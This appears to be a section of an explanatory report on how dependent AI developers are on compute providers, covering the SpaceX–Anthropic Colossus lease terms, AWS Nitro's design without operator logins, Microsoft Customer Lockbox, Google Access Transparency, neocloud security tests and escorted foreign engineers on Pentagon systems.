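Christakis and Rostoum agree, however, that one government withdrew a widely used product from the whole world within hours, and that foreign customers had no say. Whether Washington meant to target Europe matters for diplomacy, but a hospital or software company that relied on the model would have needed the same preparation either way. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to include the loss of an AI model in their business continuity plans. For a hosted model, this could simply mean testing a second model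 from a different developer, preferably one subject to a different government.

A second supplier does less to protect data. The CLOUD Act, for example, lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad, even if the customer has a backup model.

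## SpaceX's lease of the Colossus data centre to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, which develops the rival AI model Grok. Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice after an initial period, but by November they had expanded it and made it harder to end. In the earlier cases, companies cut customers off over suspected abuse, broken terms or government orders. SpaceX might cut Anthropic off simply because it wants the machines back.

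Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May. It covered more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. SpaceX had acquired the data centre in February along with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had built it in 2024 to train Grok. By May SpaceX had moved that training to the newer Colossus 2. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. Anthropic wanted the machines mainly to run Claude for its subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

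### How long the lease lasts

SpaceX had to describe the deal to investors because it was about to sell shares to the public. In its filing of 20 May, it gave a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, and said either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

A week later Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not made a multi-year commitment. He described a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need it back at some point", but promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

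SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, added an initial three-month period, after which "the agreements may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice". Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk was probably giving the shortest time the lease could last, while May 2029 was the latest it could end. The amendment also put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

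The companies then changed the terms again. Anthropic described the new terms in its share-sale filing of 26 October, which the financial newsletter article *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared with SpaceX's filing. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion and expected to have all the capacity by December.

| Date of filing | Monthly price | First date for giving notice | Earliest end |
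|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | $1.25 billion | Any time | 90 days after notice |
| 1 June | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | About early November 2026 |
| 26 October | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | Early April and late May 2027 |

### Musk's claim that SpaceX could reclaim the machines

Around the time of the announcement, Musk also wrote that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Three months earlier he had called Anthropic "evil", though he now said its senior staff had impressed him. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

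The claim that SpaceX has a right tied to harm to humanity rests on Musk's own post. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release didn't include this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. In describing the agreements in its June filing, SpaceX mentioned ending them on notice and using the capacity for its own projects, but not harm to humanity.

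SpaceX didn't file the agreements themselves. The US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked whether it had considered filing them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied that these were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice.

Musk may have meant a more ordinary clause, since cloud contracts often let the provider suspend a customer for forbidden uses, as the AWS agreement does. A special clause about harm would have added little under the June terms, because SpaceX could have given notice for any reason from about August. Such a clause would matter more under the October terms, which rule out ordinary notice until January 2027. Anthropic calls the initial periods "non-cancelable", but such contracts commonly still let one side leave if the other seriously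 breaks the terms.

Much also depends on Musk, who runs SpaceX and can choose most of its board. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than who was in charge of it. Munster thought the deal had an 80% chance of still existing in two years.

### After the first 180 days

The lease continued past its first 180 days, which ended around 2 November 2026. Under the amended terms, neither side could yet give ordinary notice at that point. SpaceX's report for the third quarter shows that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

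Later in November, Musk said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts of capacity from SpaceX (Seyfferth, *Musk*, 2026). That is about ten times what both Colossus sites provided in June. Musk benefits from advertising demand for SpaceX's machines, so the figure may be optimistic, but it is consistent with how both companies were expanding their relationship.

SpaceX would lose much more by ending the lease now than it would have in June. That protects Anthropic only as long as SpaceX would struggle to replace the income. SpaceX told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", and that it could instead use the machines for its own models.

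### Cloud companies with AI teams of their own

Anthropic's other large suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, have a similar conflict of interest because they rent chips to customers and also need them for their own AI products. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from a draft of Anthropic's filing that the company has committed $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to AWS and $31 billion to Microsoft. These totals don't show how each supplier divides its chips between its own teams and its customers, or who has to wait when there aren't enough.

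Google also rents computing power from SpaceX. Under an agreement of 5 June, it pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, from October 2026 through June 2029. After 31 December 2026, either side can give 90 days' notice of termination, according to terms quoted in a forum post, *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million* (SmokingJoe, 2026). Musk says Google wants more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Google may need the machines for its own models, for its cloud customers or for both. It has its own chips and data centres, so it would be unlikely to pay a competitor this much if it had plenty of capacity to spare.

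Google pays about $8,400 a month per GPU, while Anthropic's June terms came to about $3,800. Google may be getting newer chips, which could explain much of the difference. But a provider that can find a better-paying customer can use a notice clause to ask its current customer for more money. Musk wrote in June that SpaceX might renew Anthropic's deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

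A provider can also favour its own teams without taking machines from a customer. It could give those teams the next delivery of chips or decline to renew the customer's contract, and a notice period would not protect the customer against either.

Some large, long-term contracts give the customer less security than their length suggests, because they depend on data centres that nobody has built or financed yet. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic had about $895 billion in commitments of all kinds. About $214 billion of this could be terminated or depended on conditions, such as whether the provider could find financing or a building. Nscale, an AI computing supplier, had promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Another supplier, Lambda, had to secure a lease on its facility, or $34.9 billion of its deal would end. Anthropic warned investors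 that its providers might deliver capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all.

Commitments can bind the customer more firmly than the provider. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay billions for computing power even if demand for Claude falls, and that its own customers can leave at any time.

### What Anthropic could do in 90 days

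Ninety days' notice is long by cloud standards. AWS's default agreement lets it end the agreement on 30 days' notice, and spot customers get only minutes or seconds of warning before an interruption. In May, according to Willison, xAI gave customers less than two weeks' notice before withdrawing several hosted Grok models.

But 90 days is too short to build a replacement. SpaceX brought the first part of Colossus 1 online in 122 days, inside an existing factory building, and the first part of Colossus 2 in 91 days. For comparison, it cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre, a third of the size of Colossus 1. Even at SpaceX's fastest pace, Anthropic would get its first new machines a day after it lost the old ones, and only if it had the site, power and chips ready when the notice arrived.

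Renting would be quicker if another provider had enough free GPUs. SpaceX expected to find new customers easily because computing power for advanced AI was scarce, and the same shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to find new machines. Copying the 2 TB of weights in the earlier trillion-parameter example would take less than three minutes at 100 gigabits per second, but testing a large new cluster would take much longer, especially if it used a different type of chip.

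Anthropic's best replacement for SpaceX's machines is probably capacity it has already ordered from other suppliers. At full delivery, SpaceX's machines will cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year. Its firm longer-term commitments to other suppliers come to about $46 billion for the year to September 2027, according to figures from Cape Fear Advisors. Some of that money pays for machines Anthropic already uses, and it presumably has plans for the rest. But Anthropic says short-term capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts, so replacing SpaceX's machines with capacity under long contracts might cost much less than $37 billion a year.

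Anthropic could probably move its most important work within 90 days, but it probably couldn't replace all the machines in that time. It would then have to serve fewer requests for a while. It raised some customers' usage limits when it got Colossus 1, and could lower them again if it lost the data centre.

Anthropic can also start preparing before it receives notice. It has known since October at the latest that the first agreement could end in early April 2027, which gives it at least five months to prepare. Anthropic may even choose to leave. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up SpaceX's capacity first, because it intends to replace short-term machines with cheaper long-term ones.

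### Stopping the machines without notice

All of this assumes that SpaceX would honour the notice period. SpaceX owns and operates the Colossus clusters, so it presumably controls their power and network connections and could cut Anthropic off within minutes. Doing so without grounds would probably break the contract, and Anthropic could sue. But when Parler sued AWS, the first ruling took ten days and went against Parler. Even if Anthropic won, damages would come long after its users had lost service, and the contract might limit the amount.

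The public terms don't show who runs the software on the machines. SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" and says they include GPUs, ordinary processors, storage and networking. Its description doesn't specify whether Anthropic rents bare servers or virtual machines, whose scheduler assigns the work, or whether SpaceX's staff can log in. Even with bare servers, a competitor could use power use and network traffic to estimate roughly how heavily Claude is being used.

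If SpaceX runs the hypervisor or the storage system, it might also be able to access Claude's weights, which have to be on the machines for Claude to run. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the agreements, which gives it a legal claim if SpaceX copies them but doesn't physically prevent copying. NVIDIA offers confidential computing for the chip generations in Colossus 1, but it is unclear from the published terms whether Anthropic uses it.

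## AWS Nitro servers, built without operator logins

AWS designed its Nitro servers so that its own employees can't log in to them or read the memory of customers' machines. The published terms of Anthropic's lease, by contrast, don't show whether SpaceX's staff can log in to the machines that run Claude. An outside firm reviewed the Nitro design in 2023 and found no gaps, and AWS has since proved mathematically that one part of the software keeps customers' data separate. But AWS writes and signs that software, and a customer would probably not notice if AWS changed it. AWS can also still stop, move or delete any machine.

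### How the design keeps staff out

A conventional hypervisor relies on a privileged management system that runs on the same processors as the customers' virtual machines. This system handles the network and disks, and an administrator who logs in to it can usually reach everything on the server. AWS gradually moved the system's functions onto separate hardware and eliminated the system in a type of machine launched in 2017, according to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*.

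In a Nitro server, customers' programs run on the main board, which holds the ordinary processors and memory. The Nitro cards are small separate computers that run AWS's own software. Different cards handle the network, remote storage and local disks. One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the others and is the server's only link to AWS's control plane.

Data moves directly between a customer's virtual machine and the Nitro cards, which can encrypt it on the way to the disks or the network. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, where neither AWS staff nor customers' programs can reach them.

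The hypervisor that remains on the main board mostly divides up memory and processors. It has no network software and no shell, the command line that administrators normally use. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes a chain in which the control plane sends a command to the Controller, which passes it to the hypervisor. The Controller and the hypervisor carry out commands and reply, but never initiate communication. Even usage measurements leave the server only when the control plane requests them. AWS would treat any attempt by either component to initiate contact as a sign of a fault or an intrusion.

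A Nitro Security Chip on the main board blocks unauthorised changes to the server's firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. This is especially useful on bare-metal servers, where one customer could otherwise leave altered firmware for the next. When a server starts, the chip holds the main processors in reset until the Controller has checked the firmware. If the Controller finds that its own software has changed unexpectedly, AWS takes the server out of service.

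### Following a repair

Even the most privileged operators at AWS can maintain these servers only through a limited set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of a review by the security firm NCC Group, describe how AWS controls these commands. Suppose one server in a customer's training job keeps crashing. An engineer's work might go like this:

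1. The engineer looks at the error reports and measurements that the control plane has collected from the server.
2. The engineer obtains a token, a temporary digital pass that covers only certain commands on certain machines. Quotas limit how many machines the engineer can affect in a given period.
3. The engineer sends a command, for example to reset the machine. The server checks the permission again before acting, and AWS logs the request even if the server refuses it.
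4. If the hardware is faulty, AWS takes the server out of use, and the customer restarts the work on another one.

AWS engineers can't run their own programs on a Nitro server, install a special version of the software on a single server, or copy its memory to somewhere readable. AWS has no emergency procedure for lifting these limits. In rare cases, the limits prevent AWS from diagnosing a fault on the server itself. If the customer asks, AWS then works with them to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware. An AI developer could presumably run this test with an unimportant model instead of its valuable weights.

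Redford and Kuan also say the design forbids operators from moving data to another machine or environment. This seems to conflict with the live migration that AWS uses on some Dedicated Hosts. The ban probably applies to moves that an engineer could use to read the data, not to AWS's automatic moves between Nitro servers.

A malicious engineer could still interrupt customers' workloads. Redford and Kuan compare the worst damage to a small hardware failure, which most customers could tolerate. But losing one server stops a large training job entirely, so a single permitted command could do a lot of harm.

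### NCC Group's review

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022, and the firm published its report, *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), on 3 May 2023. The reviewers interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. They also read internal design documents on an AWS system, without taking copies. They considered what AWS's operators, Nitro's developers and other employees could each do.

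They assessed seven claims:

- Employees can't log in to the servers.
- The administrative commands can't reach customers' content.
- Employees can't read content on the servers' own disks or on encrypted remote disks.
- Employees can't read encrypted network traffic.
- Every administrative command requires permission.
- AWS logs every use of these commands.
- The servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

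NCC Group concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes the firm's finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System" that would compromise them. The claim about remote disks is limited in practice because customers can still choose unencrypted ones.

The reviewers did no hands-on testing and didn't examine in depth how AWS built any particular component. They left out the hypervisor, the cards and their software, physical security and most of the control plane. Redford and Kuan say they can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches the design. Their review is good evidence that the design AWS showed them gives its staff no way to get in, but much weaker evidence that the real servers have no bugs or undisclosed features that would allow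 access.

NCC Group's review also gives no assurance about later changes to the system, whether AWS chooses to make them or is forced to, for example by a court order or a new law.

### Firmware that AWS writes and signs

The safeguards on software updates mainly protect against individual employees. A programmer's changes must pass several checks before they reach a working server, and NCC Group found that neither a malicious operator nor a malicious Nitro developer could slip in an unauthorised feature. But AWS as a company could authorise one, and its servers would accept the new software as genuine even if it broke AWS's promises, because they check only whether AWS has approved it.

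AWS can replace the hypervisor and the cards' main software while customers' machines keep running, with almost no effect on their speed. This lets AWS fix security flaws quickly, but it also means that customers are unlikely to notice an update.

AWS offers attestation for some of the software that customers depend on. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists two forms. Since 2020, customers have been able to create Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments inside their own machines, and verify the code in them. In 2025, AWS added attestation for whole machines. A developer can use these checks to withhold the key to its model weights until they confirm that a machine is running the approved software.

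Wilson describes both as checks on the customer's own software, not on the hypervisor or the Nitro cards beneath it. The Nitro System also produces the proof, so a version built to deceive customers could presumably produce a false one. Confidential computing reduces this problem if another company makes the chip that encrypts the memory and produces the proof. The customer then has to trust that company too, but the cloud provider can't defeat the protection just by changing its own hypervisor.

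There is no public evidence that AWS has ever issued firmware to spy on a customer. It has a strong incentive not to, because it would risk losing a great deal of business if anyone found out, but a secret government order could override that incentive.

### A mathematical proof of isolation

In June 2026 AWS introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program inside the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory. The rest of the hypervisor has to send its requests through this program. Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS has formally verified the program, which means proving mathematically that it behaves correctly in every situation the proof covers, whereas testing can check only some situations.

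A program called a proof assistant checked each step of the reasoning. The model and proof are 330,000 lines long, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. They were about 260,000 lines long when AWS researchers described the work in *Nitro Isolation Engine*.

The central property, called noninterference, can be explained with two servers that are identical except that the customer's virtual machine holds different model weights on each. An observer outside that virtual machine can't tell the servers apart, and the proof shows that this remains so after both servers take the same step. Because this is true of each step, it is true of any sequence of those steps, so the observer never learns anything about the weights. If the code contained an instruction such as "set this visible number to 1 if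 that secret number is 1", the two servers could start to look different, and the proof would fail.

AWS also proved that the code follows its specification and never stops with an error or misuses memory. For this component, the work goes well beyond NCC Group's review because AWS examined the code itself.

So far, the proof covers only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the processor and the software that translates the code for it work correctly, so a flaw in the processor could leak data without contradicting the proof. The Isolation Engine also runs only on machines with Graviton5, AWS's newest general-purpose processor. The first of these, the M9g and M9gd types, have no GPUs, so the proof offers little assurance to a developer who trains on GPUs.

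AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proof. They could then check the mathematics, but would still need a way to confirm that AWS's servers run the same code.

### What the contract adds

After the review, AWS added the no-access promise to its service terms. According to AWS's statement, republished in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, the new clause says AWS personnel "do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro machines in EC2, its service for renting servers and virtual machines. Wilson still cited this commitment in 2026.

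The clause gives customers a legal claim if AWS secretly adds a way in, but they would first have to discover the breach.

AWS can also ask customers for information that its engineers can't access. Its May 2026 service terms require customers to provide information and materials related to their content when AWS reasonably requests them to check compliance. A developer whose weights AWS can't read could still have to explain what it was training. If the developer refused, AWS might treat the refusal as a breach and suspend the account.

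The no-access clause covers machines rented through EC2. Many AI customers instead use Bedrock or SageMaker, AWS's managed service for building and training models. The hardware underneath may have no operator login, but the Nitro design doesn't determine who can access data in the software that AWS runs above the hypervisor.

For its services in general, AWS says it prohibits its staff from remotely accessing customers' data, even for maintenance, and designs its systems to prevent such access. This promise has exceptions, so it is weaker than the claim that a Nitro server has no mechanism for such access.

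Under the service terms, Bedrock's automated abuse detection may apply to AI features powered by Bedrock, including a SageMaker assistant that helps customers adapt models. AWS may also process the customer's content from these features in another region to improve performance. The abuse detection means that AWS's software may examine the content for signs of misuse, though an employee doesn't necessarily read it.

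AWS also promises not to use customers' content, or data about an individual customer's usage, to compete with their products. That could matter to an AI developer that competes with Amazon. The promise limits how AWS uses this information but does not stop AWS from holding it.

### What AWS can still do to AI machines

Nitro covers nearly all the AI machines that AWS rents out. AWS says every EC2 machine type launched since the beginning of 2018 runs on Nitro. This includes the types with NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs or Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, because all these chips came out later. Wilson says the protection extends to AI accelerators, but NCC Group's report doesn't assess GPUs or Trainium separately.

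The design doesn't protect any of these machines from interruption. The hypervisor starts and stops virtual machines whenever the control plane sends a valid command. On a bare-metal server, which has no hypervisor, the Controller can stop or reset the hardware directly, and the customer's software can't prevent it. Even with the Isolation Engine, the hypervisor still controls when virtual machines are created, which resources they get and when they are moved.

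AWS can also suspend an account or delete a disk through the control plane without reading any data. Nitro was more than three years old when AWS suspended Parler in January 2021. The lack of an operator login did not prevent the suspension, because AWS didn't need to log in to Parler's machines to turn them off.

### Other clouds

According to a comparison by AWS, Microsoft's Hyper-V has a privileged management system of the kind that AWS removed. But Microsoft limits its engineers' access through temporary permissions and approvals, and in some cases asks the customer to approve access through Customer Lockbox.

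Google and Microsoft also sell confidential virtual machines, which give customers a safeguard that works even if the provider can log in to the server. AWS applies the Nitro restrictions to its modern machines by default, so customers don't have to choose a special type, but they have to rely more on AWS's assurances.

Smaller GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, vary much more. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these companies. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, looking only for publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes. At several providers, one customer could see information about others. SemiAnalysis describes individual cases but doesn't say how many providers failed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from its report.

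Some of the exposed information was fairly limited, such as machine and project names or how heavily customers used their GPUs. In the worst case, the testers could run programs on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated using two accounts they controlled. The exposed customers across these cases included banks, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency.

One provider gave each customer a separate monitoring page, but the key behind the testers' page gave access to every customer's logs and measurements. Another provider's network was so badly configured that the testers could see 80 machines, but their own four couldn't reach one another. A single key held by that provider also gave full control of every machine on the cluster. Anyone who obtained it, whether an employee or a thief, could read whatever the machines were processing, which is almost the opposite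 of the Nitro design.

Separate hardware doesn't solve the problem by itself. Many neoclouds use NVIDIA's BlueField cards, which, like Nitro cards, are small computers that handle networking and security. By default, however, a BlueField card trusts the administrator of its server. When a customer rents a whole server, that administrator is often the customer. SemiAnalysis found at least one server where the customer could reach the card. Reinstalling the server's software doesn't undo changes to the card, so one customer's tampering could affect the next.

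These results may not be typical. The providers knew that SemiAnalysis was testing them and had a reason to supply their best machines, although the provider with the faulty network said it had rushed the setup. SemiAnalysis worked mostly from a customer's position, so its tests show more about separation between customers than about what the providers' staff can do. It verified the fixes or received written confirmation of them in every case.

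According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI developers restrict these providers' access themselves. They rent bare-metal clusters and generally allow the provider's staff only read-only access. This gives them some of the protection that AWS builds into its servers, but they need the bargaining power to get such terms and the engineers to run the machines.

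## Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and just-in-time access for engineers

Microsoft's engineers can access customers' data on Azure when a repair requires it, but they have to request access each time. This system, called just-in-time access, gives an engineer temporary elevated rights for one task. Customer Lockbox passes some of the requests on to the customer, who can refuse them. Lockbox doesn't apply to emergencies, accidental exposure or legal demands, and Microsoft runs the approval system itself. AWS, by contrast, removed the operator login from its Nitro servers.

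### One support case, step by step

Suppose an AI developer rents virtual machines on Azure and one of them keeps failing. In the typical case that Microsoft describes, the repair would go like this:

1. The developer opens a support ticket, and Microsoft assigns an engineer to it.
2. The engineer tries to solve the problem with standard tools and the data that Azure itself generates about the service.
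3. If that fails, this engineer or a colleague asks the just-in-time system for elevated rights. The system considers which resources the request covers, the level of rights and how securely the engineer has logged in. For some requests, a Microsoft manager must also approve.
4. If the engineer needs direct access to customer data, Lockbox emails the developer's designated approvers. They can read the support ticket before they approve or deny the request.
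5. If an approver agrees, the engineer gets access for the time stated in the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

A case can also start with a problem that Microsoft has found, so a customer may receive a request without having asked for help.

The customer has four days to answer a request. Microsoft's documentation gives no standard limit on how long the access itself can last. Each request has a set duration, which the approver can see in the email and in the Azure portal.

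Lockbox treats an unanswered request as refused, which protects the data but can delay the repair. If the fault had stopped the 10,000-GPU training job from the earlier example, four days of waiting would waste 960,000 GPU-hours. A customer's own security rules can also cause it to miss a request. Only people who already hold the right role when Lockbox starts processing a request can approve it. At companies where administrators activate such roles only when needed, they would have to do so before they knew a request was coming. For most requests, a company can avoid this by permanently giving a few people the dedicated approver role.

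Lockbox writes each step of a request to the customer's audit logs. Microsoft's example entries cover the creation, approval, denial and expiry of requests, but not the commands the engineer ran afterwards. A customer could therefore prove that it had approved access to a disk but not know which files the engineer opened.

### What Lockbox covers

Lockbox is off by default. To turn it on, a customer needs a user with the Global Administrator role and an Azure support plan of at least the Developer level. Miller (2026) notes in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* that the feature itself is free. If a customer leaves it off, the just-in-time system presumably still applies, but Microsoft alone decides whether to grant access.

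About 40 Azure services support Lockbox. Those most relevant to AI developers are virtual machines, storage, the Kubernetes service (which runs containers), Azure AI Services, Azure AI Search and OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft's list doesn't include Azure Machine Learning, its managed service for training models. Lockbox may still cover the storage and virtual machines that its training jobs use, but customers would need to confirm this with Microsoft.

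Microsoft 365, the company's office software, has its own version of Lockbox. It covers email, SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams and Windows 365. Microsoft says it also covers everything employees type into Microsoft 365 Copilot and the answers they get. Microsoft includes it in E5, one of its business subscriptions, according to its *Introduction to Customer Lockbox*.

### When Microsoft doesn't have to ask

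Microsoft lists three situations in which it doesn't send the customer a Lockbox request.

The first exception is an emergency that calls for urgent action outside normal procedures, such as a major outage. Microsoft says these events are rare and that engineers can resolve most of them without customer data. An older version of Microsoft's documentation allowed urgent action to restore services or to prevent the loss or corruption of data. The current version also allows it "to investigate a security or abuse incident".

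The addition of abuse matters because the customer may be the one under investigation. When Microsoft investigated the Israeli defence ministry, Brad Smith said the company didn't access customers' content in that type of investigation. Lockbox's current rules would not have prevented Microsoft from accessing it if the company had judged the matter urgent. Microsoft decides what counts as urgent, though a six-week review might not have qualified.

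The second exception is incidental exposure, where an engineer repairing the platform may come across customer data without looking for it. For example, Azure's network team might record traffic passing through a faulty device, and some of it could contain a customer's data. Microsoft says engineers rarely see a meaningful amount of data this way and suggests customer-managed keys as further protection. Those keys normally protect stored data, though, so the customer would also need to encrypt its network traffic.

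In the third case, a court or government agency orders Microsoft to hand over data, for instance under the CLOUD Act, and the customer cannot use Lockbox to refuse. Microsoft may still tell the customer about the demand by other means.

### Google's log and its approval step

Google Cloud has separate tools for recording and approving its staff's access to customer data. Access Transparency records what staff do during that access, and Access Approval lets the customer approve or deny it beforehand, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency documentation*. A third tool, Key Access Justifications, attaches a reason to each request for an external key.

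The Access Transparency log has more detail than Microsoft's examples of Lockbox entries. According to Google Cloud, it records the reason for each access, any related support ticket, the resources the administrator accessed and the methods they ran. A customer that uses both tools can trace a case from the ticket through the request and approval to the access.

Customers have to turn on Google's Access Approval. It requires Access Transparency and an Enhanced or Premium support plan, according to Cloudaware, a cloud management company. Customers have to ask Google's support team to switch Access Transparency off. This is inconvenient, but it also makes it harder for an intruder in the customer's account to disable the log unnoticed.

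In a 2020 white paper, Google Cloud (2020) limited both tools to "manual, targeted" access by its administrators, and Access Approval to eligible cases of it. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists several kinds of access that don't appear in the log:

- access that the law forbids Google to tell the customer about
- access that the customer granted to Google's staff through its own permission settings, which goes into a different log if the customer has enabled it
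- access that isn't aimed at customer data, such as a query for the average size of records in a database that several customers share

Google Cloud also excludes its standard automated systems from the log, provided their code has passed authorisation and security reviews. This is reasonable because storage software handles customers' files constantly, and a log of every operation would be useless. But it means the log records access by people, while much of a provider's ability to read data lies in its software. If Google wrote a program to scan customers' files and its reviewers approved it, the scans might never appear in the log.

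Google's exception for legal orders is narrower than Microsoft's. Google omits an access from the log only if the law forbids Google from telling the customer, whereas Microsoft doesn't send a Lockbox request for any external legal demand. A log entry doesn't let the customer refuse the access, but a customer that learns of an order can try to challenge it.

### American escorts for engineers in China

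Effective supervision also depends on the supervisor understanding the work. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. American workers with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervised them.

The systems held some of the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. The Defense Department required anyone with access to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft depended on engineers in China, India and Europe, so it had the escorts enter the commands for them. Indy Crowley, who presented the plan to officials for Microsoft, said the company rejected hiring Americans to do all the work because that would have made the cloud too expensive for the government.

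A Microsoft engineer in China would open a ticket, and an escort in the United States would take it. On a Teams call, the engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall or fixing a bug. The engineer then sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system.

Many escorts couldn't tell what those commands would do. Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied some of them, advertised a position starting at $18 an hour. The job required a security clearance but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. One escort said the company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script had a harmless name such as "fix_servers.sh" but did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". In his view,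 an escort provided a recording and a witness but couldn't stop an engineer from doing harm.

US government guidelines for maintenance in secure offices already required escorts to be technically qualified. People involved in the programme, including a Microsoft cybersecurity leader, told ProPublica that they had warned the company about the risk.

Microsoft replied that its workers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data. It also cited automated checks of code and an internal review called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States looked at each request. Unlike Customer Lockbox, this internal review did not involve the customer's approval. Microsoft declined to explain how the internal review worked.

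Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice-president who helped develop the escort programme, said audit logs and other controls kept the risk minimal. Erickson thought engineers could have disrupted only a limited range of systems. The escort who described the workload was sure someone would eventually catch malicious code, but didn't know whether they would catch it before it did damage. ProPublica reported no known attack by an escorted engineer, but wrote that it was difficult to know whether there had been one.

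### What the Pentagon knew and what it changed

Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. In August, ProPublica obtained the security plan the company had sent to the Defense Department in February 2025. The 125-page plan said, about two-thirds of the way through, that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel". It didn't mention that the unscreened personnel could be foreigners working in other countries, or that the escorts might be contractors. The department's IT agency had reviewed and accepted the plan.

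Both sides were therefore partly responsible. An official who read the plan closely could have asked who the unscreened people were, but Microsoft had left out the fact most likely to make the department object. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, said he had never heard of the practice. He described the problem as the government's failure to ask the perfect question, and said Microsoft should admit it had been wrong.

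| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's clouds |
| August 2025 | The Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern, opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit |
| September 2025 | The Pentagon issued new rules on foreign engineers and their escorts |
| December 2025 | President Trump signed a ban on access from China and other adversarial countries |

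Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the programme complied with contracting rules but exposed the department to unacceptable risk. His letter documented a "breach of trust", which ProPublica pointed out was less serious than a notice that could lead the government to end Microsoft's contracts. The investigation was to check whether the engineers in China had put anything into the code. Microsoft had also used staff in China to maintain systems for the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce, and suggested it would end this too.

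The new rules allow staff from countries that are not adversaries to work on the department's systems under escort, ProPublica reported, although Hegseth had written in July that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access them. Escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned, and the provider must log who took part, where they came from, which commands they ran and which settings they changed.

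Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, reported that Congress responded to their investigation by putting the ban on staff in adversarial countries into December's $900 billion defence policy law. The Pentagon can no longer drop the ban simply by revising its own guidelines.

These rules address the escort system's two main weaknesses. A qualified escort is more likely to spot a malicious command, and a detailed log makes it easier to find out later what happened. But even an expert may struggle to judge whether a complicated script is safe during a call. AWS's Nitro servers accept only a fixed set of maintenance commands, none of which reveals customers' data, so nobody has to make that judgement.

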